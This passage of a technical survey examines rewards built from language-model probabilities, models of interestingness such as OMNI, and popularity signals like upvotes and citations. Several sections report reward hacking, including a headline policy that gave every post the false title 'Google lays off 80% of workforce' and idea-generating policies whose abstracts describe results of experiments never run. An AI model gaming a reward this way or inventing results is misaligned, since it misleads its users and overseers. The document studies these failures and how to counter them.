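Researchers encountered this problem years before anyone used probability to train chatbots. A neural translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence, and a search procedure looks for the most probable one. The usual method, beam search, builds translations word by word and keeps only the few most probable candidates at each step, so it can miss the most probable full translation. Search errors might therefore have caused the bad translations.

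In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used a search guaranteed to find a translation model's most probable output. Adding a word can only lower a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They translated 2,169 English sentences into German and measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation.

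| Search method | Most probable translation missed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable word at each step | 73.6% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 2.1 |

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. A 20-word translation in which every word has a probability of 70% has a total probability of only 0.08%, so an empty output is more probable if the model gives it even 0.1%. This happened more often with longer sentences, including almost all those with more than 40 tokens. A stronger model reduced the overall share to 25.8%.

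The BLEU scores rise and then fall as the search gets better at maximising probability, which is the pattern of overoptimisation. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, reports the same pattern for beam search alone, where BLEU peaks at 10 candidates and then declines as the translations become too short.

Correcting for length solves much of the problem in translation. On the roughly half of sentences where Stahlberg and Byrne could run the test, exact search scored 27.2. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the translation raised this to 36.4, slightly below the 37.0 of ordinary beam search. When they forced exact search to match the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9. Among translations of the right length, probability was a reasonable guide. The source sentence already determines most of what a translation should contain.

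*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compared machine-written and human text in open-ended writing, such as stories and essays. It found that methods that maximise probability produce text that is "too probable" and uses a narrower vocabulary than people do. Sampling from the model's full distribution also gave poor results. The paper's remedy, nucleus sampling, draws each token at random from the small set that holds most of the probability. This set can contain anywhere from one token to a thousand, depending on how predictable the next word is.

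Later work explained that discarding the improbable tokens helps because a model gives a little probability to tokens that no person would write in that position. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitable cutoff can guarantee that every remaining token has some chance of appearing in real text. Low probability can therefore help identify errors, even though the highest probability is a poor sign of good writing.

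### Triviality bias

In April 2026, Wang, Hou and colleagues at Peking University, Alibaba and Lanzhou University tested endogenous rewards on open-ended writing in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*. They fine-tuned models on good writing, then used each fine-tuned model's log-probabilities as the reward for further training. The policies drifted towards stock phrases and lost variety, which the researchers call triviality bias. Their proof generalises the coin example. In any given context, the expected reward is the average of the tokens' scores, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it is highest when the policy always chooses the top-scoring token.

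Their correction compares two versions of the model. Let p be a token's probability after fine-tuning on good writing, and g its probability before. With the settings they used, the corrected reward is

ln p + 3 (1 − p)² ln(p / g).

The ratio p/g is large when a token is much more common in good writing than the original model would predict. The factor (1 − p)² turns the correction off for tokens that are nearly certain anyway. Three invented tokens show the effect:

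| Token | p | g | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable in any text | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| More common in good writing | 0.20 | 0.02 | −1.61 | 2.81 |
| Less common in good writing | 0.20 | 0.40 | −1.61 | −2.94 |

On LongBench-Write, a test of long-form writing, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 83.1. Training with the plain endogenous reward raised the score to 84.5, and the corrected reward raised it to 86.3. For literature and the arts on another benchmark, the three scores were 63.1, 64.6 and 67.8. So the plain reward improved scores despite the loss of variety, and the correction usually improved them further. With a different starting model, however, the plain reward scored slightly higher than the corrected one in two of nine categories.

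Wang and colleagues also had three language models pick out the best sentences in 10,000 texts. On average, the plain reward scored these sentences slightly lower than ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08), while the corrected reward scored them higher (−0.80 against −0.93). But language models also graded all the writing benchmarks, so these results show that the correction brings one automated score closer to another. The mathematics results are firmer because the problems have known answers. A fine-tuned Qwen model's average on these problems rose from 44.1 to 48.9 with the plain reward and to 50.2 with the corrected one.

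The correction cannot remove the incentive to collapse. The proof that the best policy always picks the top-scoring token applies to any fixed table of scores, including the corrected one, so the correction changes only which token comes top. Variety declined more slowly with the correction, but this is an experimental finding over 1,000 training steps. The correction also depends on ln p, the term it is meant to correct. Without ln p in the formula, the LongBench-Write score fell to 76.2, well below the score before any reinforcement learning.

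### Why language models make poor implicit reward models

A different way to get a reward from probabilities does use human comparisons. Developers train a language model to make preferred answers more probable and rejected answers less probable, then score an answer by how much its probability has changed:

score = β ln(π(answer | prompt) / π₀(answer | prompt)),

where π₀ is the model before this training and β is a constant. The trained model is then an implicit reward model. An explicit reward model can start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons, but it calculates its score from the model's internal representation of the whole answer.

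Implicit reward models tend to do worse on new examples than explicit ones. One proposed explanation is that they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. Their implicit reward model recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time, slightly better than the explicit one, but produced no correct routes itself.

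Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to the wording of answers. In one experiment, they trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement over four expressing disagreement. Both learned this perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the phrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models mostly reversed the preference when the wording changed.

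The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so training that makes "Yes" more probable must make other tokens less probable. "Sure" may be one of them because it fits the same position. By contrast, an explicit reward model that learns to reward "Yes" usually rewards "Sure" too, because its internal representations of the two tend to be similar.

The pattern was less extreme with ordinary preference data. Across six language models, implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones when Razin and colleagues paraphrased the test answers or translated them into French or Spanish. The implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

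These experiments did not test Li and colleagues' proposed reward, which needs no preference training. But that reward has a related weakness, because it also scores a particular string of words. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 50% and "Sure" 5%, their rewards differ by 2.3 points although the two replies mean the same thing.

Developers can avoid this by asking the model whether an answer is good and using the probability of "Yes" as the score. Li and colleagues note that this is a special case of their formula, with the question and answer as the prompt and "Yes" as the response. But the score measures something quite different from the probability of the answer itself, since the model can give "Yes" a high probability even when the answer is unusual. Razin and colleagues found that models trained to score answers this way behave much like explicit reward models.

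### Rewarding predictions of real text

The probability of text can also serve as a reward without letting the policy choose which text to score. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the policy sees the beginning of a human-written document, reasons about what comes next and makes a prediction. It receives a reward of 1 if the prediction matches the document's next words and 0 otherwise.

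They applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions and skipping tokens that were easy to predict. On the hardest tokens in new documents, accuracy rose from 20.4% to 23.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a project led by NVIDIA, use a graded reward instead. They compare the probability of the real next token after the model has reasoned with the probability from a slowly updated copy that does not reason:

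reward = ln p(next token | text, reasoning) − ln p(next token | text).

If reasoning raises the probability of the real token from 20% to 50%, the reward is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability from 20% to 10%, the reward is about −0.69.

RLP raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics and science benchmarks from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it only to 30.9. Because reasoning takes extra computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the methods with equal computing budgets. Ordinary training then used 35 times as much text and scored 38.0, against 43.4 for RLP. Part of RLP's advantage remained after identical post-training.

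These rewards are harder to game because the human author fixed the right answer before training began. A policy that always predicts a common word such as "the" gets no reward wherever the author wrote something else. Dong and colleagues similarly argue that their reward is harder to game because it uses a simple rule instead of a learned model.

The coin shows the difference in the mathematics. Suppose a policy gives heads a probability of q, and the score is the log-probability it gave to the result of a real toss. Its expected score is

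0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q).

The policy's probabilities and the coin's have swapped places from the earlier formula. The score is now highest at q = 0.6, where it is −0.67. At q = 0.99 it falls to −1.85, because each tails result incurs a large penalty. RLP's reward works this way, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that its expected value equals the improvement in prediction that the reasoning brings. The all-or-nothing reward in Reinforcement Pre-Training is less strict, since a policy can maximise it by guessing "heads" every time. Even then, the policy is right only 60% of the time, because it cannot affect how the coin lands.

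Both methods can be vulnerable to reward hacking. A policy could earn rewards by memorising documents, and either method can reward false or unreadable reasoning if it helps the prediction. In RLP, the copy used for comparison is an average of the policy's past versions, so the policy can influence part of its score. Hatamizadeh and colleagues make the copy lag behind the policy to discourage reward hacking.

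A larger limitation is that these rewards measure how well a policy predicts text, which is weak evidence of how well it writes. A policy gets the same reward for predicting an author's mistake as for predicting a correct statement. The rewards also require a real continuation to compare against, so they can't be used for a research idea that nobody has written about yet.

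## Asking a language model what is interesting

Someone has to decide which new research ideas, mathematical conjectures or robot tasks deserve effort. Systems that invent their own tasks face this decision constantly, because there are endless possible tasks and most are pointless. Researchers first tried to define what is interesting with a formula, but more recently they have started asking a language model.

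### Hand-written measures of interest

The simplest formula rewards novelty. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can stop a system from reaching it. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit of a maze may settle in a dead end right beside it. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the exit and favours robots that behave differently from earlier ones:

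novelty(x) = average distance from x to the k most similar behaviours so far.

Surprisingly, novelty search reached solutions more consistently in experiments than pursuing the goal directly did. But the result depends on how a programmer describes behaviour. If the description includes every turn of the wheels, a robot can count as novel by wobbling in new ways at the start of a maze. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) warns that too detailed a description can draw the search into regions irrelevant to the task. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains".

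Another measure is prediction error, which favours whatever the learner predicts badly. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) reviews such measures and describes the best-known failure of this one, the noisy TV problem. A learner rewarded for prediction error will watch television static forever because static stays unpredictable, even though it contains nothing to learn.

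Learning progress avoids this by counting only improvement, and an agent can't improve at predicting static. But many learnable things are not worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware because each slightly new configuration offers a little progress.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's measure, compression progress, is the reduction in

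bits needed to describe the model + bits needed to describe the data, given the model.

Suppose a learner's records take up 10,000 bits, and it finds a pattern that takes 500 bits to state and shrinks the records to 6,000 bits. Its progress is the 3,500 bits saved. This figure is available only after the learner has done the work, so a system choosing among a million tasks would have to train on all of them to find out which were worth training on. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore try to predict future progress from past progress. In their mathematical setting, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Using this rule still requires some initial effort on every candidate task.

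### The OMNI algorithm

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the formula with a language model, which they call a model of interestingness. People often write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their writing should already have learned these judgements. Their method, OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), combines the model's judgements with learning progress.

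The algorithm first measures how often the agent succeeds at each task, and adjusts for luck by subtracting the success rate of an agent that acts at random and rescaling. It then keeps two running averages of the result, one that responds quickly and one that lags behind. Learning progress is the gap between them after a transformation that magnifies changes at low success rates:

progress = |f(recent) − f(gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)).

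Progress is about 0.18 if the lagging average is 5% and the recent one is 10%, but only 0.007 if they are 85% and 90%. Because the formula takes the absolute value, forgetting a task also counts as progress. Tasks with more progress get a larger weight, so the agent practises them more often.

Next, the algorithm sorts the tasks into interesting and boring. It puts the task with the highest success rate into the interesting set, then asks the language model which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do that task. It repeats both steps with the unlabelled tasks until every task has a label. For example, if "collect wood" comes first, the model should label "collect 2 wood" as boring, but not "place table".

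Finally, OMNI multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. If there are 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks, all with equal learning progress, the multiplication reduces the share of practice the agent spends on boring tasks from 86% to 0.6%.

### Crafter, BabyAI and AI2-THOR

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They selected 15 tasks from the game as interesting and added 90 boring ones, numerical repeats such as "collect 7 wood". They also added 1,023 extremely challenging tasks, designed so that the agent always failed. They used GPT-3 as the model of interestingness.

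BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows instructions such as "go to a red ball". The researchers used 1,364 tasks of up to five instructions each, with GPT-4 as the judge. In AI2-THOR, a realistic simulated kitchen, GPT-4 also invented the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in Crafter and BabyAI, and 60% in AI2-THOR.

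| Method | Crafter, interesting (of 15) | Crafter, interesting and boring (of 105) | BabyAI | AI2-THOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

Uniform sampling was a weak baseline in Crafter because 91% of the tasks it drew were impossible, so comparing OMNI with learning progress alone is more informative. OMNI learned more of the interesting tasks, and also more tasks overall, even though it hardly practised the boring ones. Boring tasks often need little practice of their own, since an agent that has learned to collect wood can usually collect it twice.

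These results show that the filter helps an agent learn, but they are weaker evidence that GPT-3 shares human ideas of what is interesting. Zhang and colleagues decided themselves which tasks were boring. They also built an "oracle" that applied their labels perfectly, and OMNI did almost as well with GPT-3 as with the oracle. So GPT-3 could largely reproduce the researchers' labels, which no outside group of people had checked. The Crafter prompt also partly revealed the rule the researchers used to create the boring tasks. In one of its three worked examples, an agent that can collect wood should find "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" uninteresting.

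A follow-up experiment is more convincing because it added compound tasks, such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", which the worked examples did not cover. OMNI learned 96 tasks, compared with 67 for learning progress alone and 101 for the oracle. The researchers also tried replacing GPT-3 with a formula that grouped task descriptions by the similarity of their embeddings. The formula had worked as well as GPT-3 on simple repeats, but it did significantly worse once compound tasks were added. It counted a longer description as new even when the agent could already do both halves of the task.

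The AI2-THOR prompt contained no worked examples, so GPT-4 had to rely more on what it had learned in training. But the researchers asked it for tasks that were both interesting and learnable, while the two baselines used random combinations of kitchen states, most of which were too difficult. OMNI's lead may therefore come as much from GPT-4's ability to pick feasible tasks as from its ability to pick interesting ones.

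### Interesting to whom?

Zhang and colleagues added synonyms to Crafter, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood" were the same task under two names. GPT-3 labelled the second name boring, as most people would. This was a mistake. Practising both was useful because the agent did not understand English and had to learn the meaning of each phrase separately. OMNI learned only 307 tasks in this setting, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. When the researchers told GPT-3 in the prompt that the agent saw synonyms as completely different tasks, OMNI learned 393.

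This is Herrmann and Schmidhuber's main objection to OMNI. In their view, it in effect selects what a human would want to learn next, which may not suit a machine that learns differently and knows different things. They add that a language model has no special access to what it could itself learn next. They accept that the approach works in practice, but doubt that it will extend to areas where people have no intuitions to write down. The synonym experiment supports the first part of their objection, but it also shows that a sentence of explanation can sometimes fix the problem if somebody notices it.

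### Filtering and maximising

OMNI uses the language model's judgement as a filter. GPT-3 labels each task as interesting or boring, but the agent's reward for completing a task does not depend on the label. Nothing in Crafter is optimised to make a task look more interesting than it is, and a task that barely passes the filter is treated the same as one GPT-3 would have rated much higher.

The alternative is to score candidates for interest and pick the one with the highest score, which makes errors matter much more. Suppose a judge used as a filter passes 90% of good tasks and 5% of dull ones, and that 200 of 1,000 candidates are good. It passes 180 good tasks and 40 dull ones, so 18% of the selected tasks are dull, and that share stays the same with 10,000 candidates of the same kind. Now suppose the judge scores tasks instead, and one candidate in 1,000 is a dull task whose odd wording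 earns the highest possible score. A system that keeps the best of ten candidates will pick such a task about 1% of the time. This rises to 63% with 1,000 candidates and 99% with 5,000.

The difference is partly one of degree, because a strict filter is a form of maximisation. A filter that passes a fraction p of candidates moves the distribution by a KL divergence of ln(1/p). Passing half of them moves it by 0.7 nats, while passing one in 1,000 moves it by 6.9 nats, slightly more than best-of-1,000. Filters and scores can also work together. *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* notes that organisms in nature only have to survive and reproduce, and adds similar minimal criteria to novelty search, so that candidates must be viable before their novelty counts.

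A filter also stops offering protection if a system learns to pass it. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law and expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a system optimises against it. For example, they say that if a task generator were trained to produce tasks that the model labels as interesting, those labels might become much less informative. They suggest continually updating the model with new human ratings.

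### OMNI-EPIC and later systems

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A language model reads a sample of past successes and failures and proposes a new task in words. A language model then writes the code for a simulated world, including the reward. Before training starts, a second model of interestingness compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and discards the task if it adds nothing new. An agent then tries to learn the task, and the result goes into the archive.

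The archive lets the tasks build on one another. In one run, an agent learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, and its next task was a bridge with both. After an agent failed to push a box on a moving platform, later platform tasks did not include pushing.

In that run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at six, and the second check discarded one. A filter that passes 22 of 23 candidates shifts the distribution by only 0.04 nats, so the check applied very little selection pressure. Most of the influence of human ideas about what is interesting must have come through the generator, whose prompt also asked for interesting tasks. But the generator was not trained against the second check, so it had no chance to learn to produce uninteresting tasks that pass it.

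Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version without an archive and another without a model of interestingness. The full system produced a wider spread of tasks, as measured by text embeddings. It also did better on a measure of progress that counts tasks that an agent can learn and has solved, and that are interesting given what came before. However, a language model judges whether a task is interesting, so the measure favours a system that selects tasks with the same kind of judgement. The spread of tasks is more independent evidence, although different descriptions of the same idea can have different embeddings, as happened in Crafter.

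Later systems apply similar judgements to research. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) surveys several of them. The AI Scientist, from 2024, uses language models to review its research ideas. MECA and Moonshine, both from 2026, propose mathematical conjectures and use critic agents to assess the value of each one. Other researchers have returned to formulas. In 2025, George Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write programs that rate mathematical concepts, and kept those that led to the discovery of more concepts. In 2026, Patel and colleagues scored theorems by dividing the length of the proof by the length of the statement.

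Few of these projects checked their measure against what people choose, and the studies comparing human and model judgements disagree. Gangloff cites work by Mishra and colleagues (2025), who found that language models do not reliably match people's views of which mathematics problems are interesting. Gu and Krenn (2024) had research group leaders rate ideas. GPT-4o ranked an idea the leaders found interesting above one they did not about 67% of the time, slightly more often than a model trained on such ratings.

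### Which theorems do mathematicians single out?

In November 2026, Gangloff tested a language model's judgement on a much larger scale. The test used Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every proof. It contains about 237,000 hand-written theorems, most of them minor steps towards something else. Gangloff looked for three signs that mathematicians had singled out a theorem:

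- **Marked:** the documentation of its file lists it as a main result (3,205 theorems).
- **Listed:** it appears on one of four curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems or an undergraduate curriculum.
- **Named:** its description gives it a name, such as Fermat's little theorem (1,684 theorems).

The three groups hardly overlap. These labels record real decisions by experts, but they also reflect things other than interest. For example, a curriculum may include a theorem because it is easy to teach. The same is true of citations, which other researchers have turned into rewards.

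Gangloff then compared two ways of predicting the labels. One was a weighted sum of 15 features of the theorem, such as the lengths of its statement and proof and the number of layers of earlier results it builds on. The other was an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which rated each theorem from 0 (a routine lemma) to 9 (a famous landmark) without seeing its name.

The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not. Random guessing scores 0.5.

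| Method | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of earlier results only | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features used information from the proof, which the judge had not been given. When Gangloff gave the judge the proofs of about 24,000 theorems, the judge roughly tied with the features on marked and named theorems and scored higher on listed ones (0.820 to 0.775). Combining the two still gave the best results, so each captured something the other missed. Data on how often later proofs used a theorem added nothing to the features, so a system can estimate a theorem's interest without waiting for that data.

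An AUROC of 0.78 is less impressive when interesting theorems are rare, and only 1.4% of the theorems are marked as main results. If the scores follow bell curves, a cutoff that flags 10% of the other theorems would catch about 43% of the main results. About 94% of the flagged theorems would not be main results. Some of these may still be interesting, but a system that pursued every flagged theorem would do a lot of routine work.

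### How much of the judgement is shared

Gangloff also asked whether the three groups of people value the same things. One set of weights, shared by all three, predicted the labels almost as well as weights fitted to each label separately. The measure was

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with own weights − 0.5).

For marked theorems this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5), or 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones. The shared weights favour theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, build on many layers of earlier results and connect to several areas of mathematics. Algebraists and probabilists did not need separate weights, although individual authors had small, stable preferences.

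This is encouraging for anyone who wants a single model of interestingness, at least within mathematics. But the percentages describe only the part of people's choices that the 15 features can predict. None of the features measures elegance, so two mathematicians could disagree about it without changing the result. The people behind the labels also share much of their training. When Gangloff applied the weights to Metamath, a library built by a different community, they worked nearly as well as Metamath's own weights on Metamath's list of 100 famous theorems (0.769 against 0.778). For results with names like "commutative law", the transferred weights did worse than guessing (0.416).

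### The judge and the canon

The judge's clearest advantage over the features was on the curated lists. Memory of famous theorems seems unlikely to explain this, because the judge did slightly worse than the features on named theorems, and its lead was about the same on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of landmarks. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list. Whether a theorem belongs to the canon is a fact about the community, so it can't be read off any feature of the theorem or its proof.

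The results of a test on later additions to the lists fit this explanation. Gangloff fitted the features to the lists as they stood at four dates and predicted which theorems curators would add afterwards. The judge did better than the features at all four dates, with AUROCs between 0.845 and 0.891. But its top picks included Roth's theorem and the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which were famous long before curators added them to Mathlib's lists.

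This advantage should disappear for a result unlike anything in the canon. The judge does seem to handle ordinary new research. In papers posted after its release, it predicted which results would appear in their introductions with an AUROC of 0.702, slightly better than for older papers. But the newer papers mostly extend established fields, so their main results probably resemble ones the judge has seen before.

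New concepts are harder to judge. Mathlib's documentation also lists main definitions, and on these the judge scored only 0.549, close to guessing. The features available when someone writes a definition scored 0.609, and later usage scored 0.677. A definition is valuable because of the theorems it makes possible, and those may not exist yet. Gangloff suggests that an exploring system should keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. This takes more time and computation than asking a language model, and it has the same drawback as compression progress, since the system must do the work before it can judge the result.

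All of these tests measure prediction on theorems that mathematicians wrote for their own reasons, without trying to impress the judge. Gangloff came closest to testing a system that generates its own candidates in an experiment with 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. A language model wrote variants of each one, such as special cases and weaker versions, and an automated prover confirmed that they were true. With trivial variants removed, the judge ranked the original first in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for guessing. In most groups, then, it rated a machine-written variant above the original. A system that generated many variants and kept the highest-rated one would often make the same choice.

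The features would be easy to exploit too. Gangloff notes that a routine computation can need a long proof for a short statement, which raises one of the features with a positive weight. A system rewarded for the feature score could raise a theorem's score without changing the theorem, by adding needless steps to the proof or taking a detour through another field.

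## Learning a reward from citations, upvotes and audiences

A model of interestingness relies on judgements that a language model picked up while learning to predict text. Developers can also train a model directly on records of what people chose to cite, upvote or buy, which are plentiful because people make these choices anyway. But someone who upvotes a headline isn't grading the article, and a model trained on upvotes learns whatever predicts them.

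OpenAI used a record of this kind in 2019 to choose the training text for GPT-2. It kept only pages whose links on Reddit had at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes), which it treated as a sign that other users had found the page interesting, educational or funny. OpenAI used the score only as a filter, so it treated a page with 300 karma the same as one with 3. Popularity is a riskier measure when a policy writes new text to maximise it.

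### Hacker News headlines

The blog post *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time …* (2024), by OpenPipe founder Kyle Corbitt, describes a reward model that predicts how many upvotes a story will get on Hacker News, a technology forum. Corbitt trained the model on 114,000 stories. Its predictions were typically off by a factor of about three, so a story predicted to get 30 upvotes might well get 10 or 90.

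Corbitt, who posts on the forum as kcorbitt (2024), gave the model each story's author and date as well as its title and text. In the forum's discussion of the project, one reader objected that the model would rely on the easiest clue, such as the author's name, instead of the quality of the writing. The author's name does help predict upvotes, even though changing it wouldn't improve the story. But leaving it out could make matters worse. If a popular author prefers short titles, a model trained without the names may learn to score short titles higher. A policy trained on its scores would then shorten every title for no benefit.

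In *How to Train Your Agent* (2025), a conference talk, Corbitt described later training a policy to write titles that would score well with such a model. For about the first thousand steps, Corbitt thought the titles were improving. Around step 1,200 the score jumped. The policy had begun to ignore the posts and give every one the same title, "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

Corbitt conceded that this headline probably would attract upvotes, so the reward model may have predicted its popularity correctly even though the headline was false. Forum users usually choose titles that fit their posts, so the training data probably contained few examples of readers punishing a mismatch. Corbitt added an LLM judge to compare each title with its post and check for unsupported claims, and reports that this fixed the problem.

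### Predicting which paper gets more citations

Citations are harder to earn than upvotes and usually come from people who know the field. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, use them for what they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They started with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, since older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. Papers with 100 and 80 citations would not qualify, because the lead is only 20%. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them from physics.

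The judge, SciJudge, is a language model that receives the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers. It writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. The reward is 1 if it picks the paper with more citations and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each pair, and the training algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

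If two of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one has about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable, including those in the reasoning that led to the answer. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the pair has no effect.

Tong and colleagues tested the models on each pair in both orders and gave credit only if the model was right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always answering "A" would score zero. The table shows the percentage of pairs two Qwen models got right before and after training.

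| Test | Qwen3-4B before | After | Qwen3-30B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, same fields and years | 58.1 | 77.3 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers from 2025 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Review scores at a machine-learning conference | 65.3 | 79.4 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention | 70.5 | 82.6 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Biology preprints | 53.1 | 56.3 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

On the main test, the trained 30B model slightly outscored GPT-5.4 Thinking, which got 81.6% without this training. Some smaller models improved far more, but part of their gain came from becoming less sensitive to the order of the papers. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and a starting score so far below guessing means that its answers had mostly depended on that order.

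The judge's training also transferred partly to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained the 30B model only on computer science papers, its accuracy on physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% after training on all fields.

Training raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points even on papers published after both Qwen3 models were released, so memorised citation counts cannot explain the gains. Author fame cannot explain them either, because both models also improved in a test where each pair of papers came from the same computer science academic.

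However, the pairs were easy to tell apart. In the main test, the more cited paper had at least 32 more citations than the other, and at least twice as many. The conference papers came from the top and bottom tenth of each year's submissions, with a median gap of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. A researcher choosing between several promising ideas has to judge much smaller differences.

### Training a model to propose ideas

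Tong and colleagues then used the 4B judge as the reward for a second model, SciThinker. This policy receives the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. It writes eight proposals for each paper. The judge compares every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and the reward for a proposal is

comparisons won / 7.

A proposal that wins five of its seven comparisons gets a reward of 0.71. The average reward in a group of eight proposals is always 0.5, regardless of their quality. The tournament therefore ranks proposals within a group, but the average training reward doesn't measure whether proposals improve over time.

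For each of 200 papers, Tong and colleagues compared proposals from before and after training, with three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voting on each pair. The trained 30B policy won 81.5% of the comparisons when the judge used during training had been trained on citations, and 73.0% when the judge was a Qwen model without that training. Since 50% would mean no improvement, most of the gain did not require citation data. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points, or 17 of the 200 comparisons. On papers published later in 2025, it added 12.5 points.

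The evaluation also used the same prompt as the training. Both the SciThinker reward model and the three graders were asked which of two papers had the higher citation count. In favour of this method, the graders' majority vote was right on 84.4% of the pairs of real papers. But published abstracts normally describe completed work, whereas the sample proposals in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* report the results of experiments that never took place. One abstract proposes a training method called UG-VR and describes "empirical validation" in mathematics, programming and science.

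The policy also wrote such claims before training, so the tournament did not introduce them. But neither the judge nor the graders could check the claims, and promising results may well make an abstract look more citable. Presentation also seems to have counted. One of Gemini 3 Pro's reasons for preferring the UG-VR proposal was that it was "better-branded".

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out any of the ideas. Their results show that a policy can learn to write abstracts that language models predict will attract citations. No one yet knows whether the studies would attract citations or be worth doing.

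### What a citation count leaves out

Even a model that predicted citations perfectly would only be predicting popularity. Researchers may cite a paper because they used its dataset, because it surveys a crowded field or because they think it is wrong. SciJudge's accuracy on conference reviews suggests that it has learned something about quality, which reviewers are supposed to assess. But it did about as well on Altmetric scores, which count mentions in places such as news reports and social media. Tong and colleagues themselves say these scores measure attention, not scientific quality.

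A feature can also predict citations without causing them. Suppose 20% of papers whose abstracts announce a new dataset become highly cited, compared with 5% of other papers. The announcement is a good predictor because there is usually a dataset that people can use. But a policy can add the same sentence to every proposal without making a dataset. The judge would then raise its estimate from 5% to 20%, although the real chance of success had not changed. Testing the judge on more published papers would not reveal this error, because their abstracts mostly describe work that was actually done.

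Citations record what researchers valued in the past, often only the recent past. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as its expected citations over an unlimited future, but they counted citations to the 2025 papers in July 2026, when the oldest had been out for less than 19 months. They note that some important papers attract few citations at first. A judge trained in the early 2000s, when neural networks were out of fashion, would probably have marked down much of the work that led to today's language models.

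### One researcher's taste

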